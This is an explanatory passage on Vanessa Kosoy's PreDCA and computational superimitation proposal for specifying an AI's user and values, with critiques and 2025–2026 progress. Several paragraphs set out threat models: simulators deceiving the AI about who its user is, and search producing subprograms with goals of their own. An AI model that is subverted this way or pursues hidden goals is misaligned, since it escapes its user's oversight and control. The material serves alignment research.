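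Kosoy was more concerned that a simulator might run a version of the woman that is convincing on the AI's camera but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user. Kosoy suggested that the definition could accept crude agents as candidates. Alternatively, anything that imitates the woman well enough may have to be an agent with similar goals, and then no new rule would be needed. Kosoy said settling this would probably take more mathematics.

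In 2023 she gave a more general reason to expect the AI not to be fooled by simulators. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Simulators have more reason to reproduce what Alice observes, so if she treats her own observations as special, she has more reason than Bob to think she is in a simulation. If Alice is the AI and Bob is its user, they may then have very different beliefs. In the physicalist theory, neither treats their own observations as special. Alice watches Bob closely, so anyone who simulates her has to simulate him too, and he should give the simulation hypothesis as much weight as she does.

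Kosoy conjectures that two such agents in the same universe, with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. If this holds for the AI and the woman, simulators can't convince the AI of anything she wouldn't also believe. The conjecture is informal and applies only if she reasons as the theory describes, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether she does. It also wouldn't protect her if she herself believed she lived in a simulation.

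*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes another possible defence. Researchers could study which simple universes produce intelligent life, what those beings would want and what resources they would have. Kosoy calls this subject metacosmology. In principle, researchers could use the results to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulators. She thinks this might be very difficult in practice, and that the knowledge could be dangerous because it might expose people to blackmail by the simulators they were studying.

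Some critics thought the focus on simulators missed a more ordinary danger. Soto argues that, given PreDCA's structure, the only way to change what the AI does is to change its hypotheses about the world. A commenter answered that a real AI can't check every hypothesis and every plan, so it has to search using shortcuts, and that search might produce programs with goals of their own. Kosoy aims to find a learning algorithm with a proof that this won't happen. When the critic doubted that any procedure could guard against so many possible attacks, she pointed to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack within their assumptions, even though the number of possible attacks is vast. The comparison shows that such a proof isn't hopeless, but PreDCA doesn't yet have the algorithm it needs.

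### The preference for more computation

In the original theory, the only preferences that could affect an agent's choices were those for more computations to run. Kosoy and Appel call this strange consequence the monotonicity principle. Their mathematics could show that the world is running a computation, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might always reveal it. An agent that plans for the worst must therefore assume that any computation it dislikes may be running no matter what the agent does, so its dislike can't affect its choices.

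Under the theory, a world containing a simulated prisoner in agony must count as at least as good as an otherwise identical world without the prisoner. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must treat death as the worst possible outcome, and making another copy of itself can never leave it worse off. In Kosoy and Appel's version, such an agent judges its situation by its best-off copy.

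People don't have preferences like these, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. An AI built on the theory could correctly infer the woman's horror at the prisoner and have no way to act on it. In 2023 Kosoy thought the difference might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run the computations the woman objected to. Even so, a definition of values that can't represent wanting to prevent something leaves out a large part of most people's values.

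Proposed responses include accepting the consequences, or a "cheap way" to escape them, which is to keep only the accounts of the world in which as few computations as possible are running. The second is expected to damage the theory's ability to learn, because it breaks the rule that better information should never add possibilities.

In April 2025, Ogren published a solution that repairs that escape, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. It keeps the accounts with the fewest running computations, then adds what is needed to make the result a consistent hypothesis. The AI can now conclude that a computation isn't running, and can therefore prefer that it not run, so a definition based on the theory can include the woman's wish that nobody suffer.

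The repair has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected. If the AI starts with no information about how a program's output relates to physics, the new method leads to the confident conclusion that the two are unrelated. If the AI then learns that the program's output is 1, the method leads to the conclusion that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out. Ogren mentions this in a footnote and regards the monotonicity problem as solved. He thinks the biggest remaining gap is the lack of any learning theory for these agents. Without one, nobody can tell how much harm the drawback does.

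### Physicalist superimitation

Kosoy's 2023 version of the proposal is called physicalist superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much better than that agent does. The specification has four steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the world, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
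3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, judging the outcome under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's user.

A more elaborate version also infers what each possible user believes, then uses Nash bargaining among all the possible users. Nash bargaining picks the outcome with the highest product of gains over a fallback, which here is the policy from step 4. For example, gains of 0.3 and 0.3 (product 0.09) beat gains of 0.7 and 0.1 (product 0.07). Any simulator who gets past step 2 would be one of the bargainers.

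Kosoy counts an AI as successful if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The standard uses the user's beliefs, even if better ones are possible, because someone choosing which AI to run can only judge the choice by what they believe at the time. An AI that starts from the same beliefs and then collects more evidence will still end up better informed.

Superimitation has its own difficulty. Kosoy assumes that an observer can infer a utility function almost exactly only from someone who pursues it almost perfectly, but nobody can do much better than such a person. If the woman is far from perfect, the AI has room to improve on her, but errors in the inferred function may cancel the improvement. Kosoy's most promising answer is to give the AI a faster computer. The woman might be doing nearly as well as anyone could with her limited ability to think,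 and the AI could pursue the same goals with a greater ability. This makes sense for a chess player who runs out of time, but it is less convincing for the cake, since the woman already knows that she would rather have fruit.

Even a perfect agent's policy doesn't determine its utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be essentially the same. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a commenter's question led her to concede that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. If an agent never takes some action, we can change its utility function so that everything after that action is worth zero, and the agent will behave exactly as before. For example, if the woman never moves abroad, her behaviour is the same whether she thinks life abroad would be worthless or pleasant but slightly worse than staying. An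 AI that could make living abroad much better would need to know which she thinks. Kosoy suggested ways to fix the conjecture, and other versions of it may be true.

She also replies to the objection that humans don't have utility functions. She argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is safe or good is already using a model in which people have reasonably definite values, because otherwise the question has no meaning. She compares this to the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

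This is a good defence of using utility functions as an approximation, but the Sun is an easy case because moving its edge slightly barely affects anything astronomers calculate. By contrast, two utility functions that describe a woman's life equally well can lead a powerful AI to build very different worlds. Kosoy accepts that philosophical argument alone can't settle whether the approximation is good enough, and wants to develop the theory and see whether it fails.

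### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy has since renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism "formal computational realism" and physicalist superimitation "computational superimitation", or COSI. The 2023 account described the proposal as informal and outlined a plan in which researchers would first build a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic one, and finally a working system.

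Most of the work since then has been on the underlying theory of learning. Kosoy has written a paper on learners that are allowed to give several answers at once, and Appel is the first author of another on making decisions with sets of probability distributions. Kosoy has also lectured on the programme, and in January 2026 she was taking applications from researchers who wanted her as a mentor. A paper on predicting sequences followed in April. This research might eventually supply the learning theory that Ogren found missing, but none of it identifies a user or infers a person's values.

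One reviewer considers the programme underrated and argues that if AI systems are going to automate safety research, somebody has to work out which problems they should solve. Another likes its mathematics but expects other approaches to do more to reduce the risk. Kosoy complains that there are more problems ready to work on than researchers able to work on them.

Somebody also worried that she and Appel might decide on their own that the specification was right and build a superintelligence with it. Speaking for herself and her research group, CORAL, she said that she does hope to build one based on COSI or a successor. She would do so only if the theory were much more developed, researchers had tested its assumptions against other sciences and in small working models, and waiting longer were impossible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused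 to pause. The plan doesn't cover what CORAL should do if other projects reach superintelligence before the theory is ready. She would support a worldwide moratorium that applied to CORAL too.
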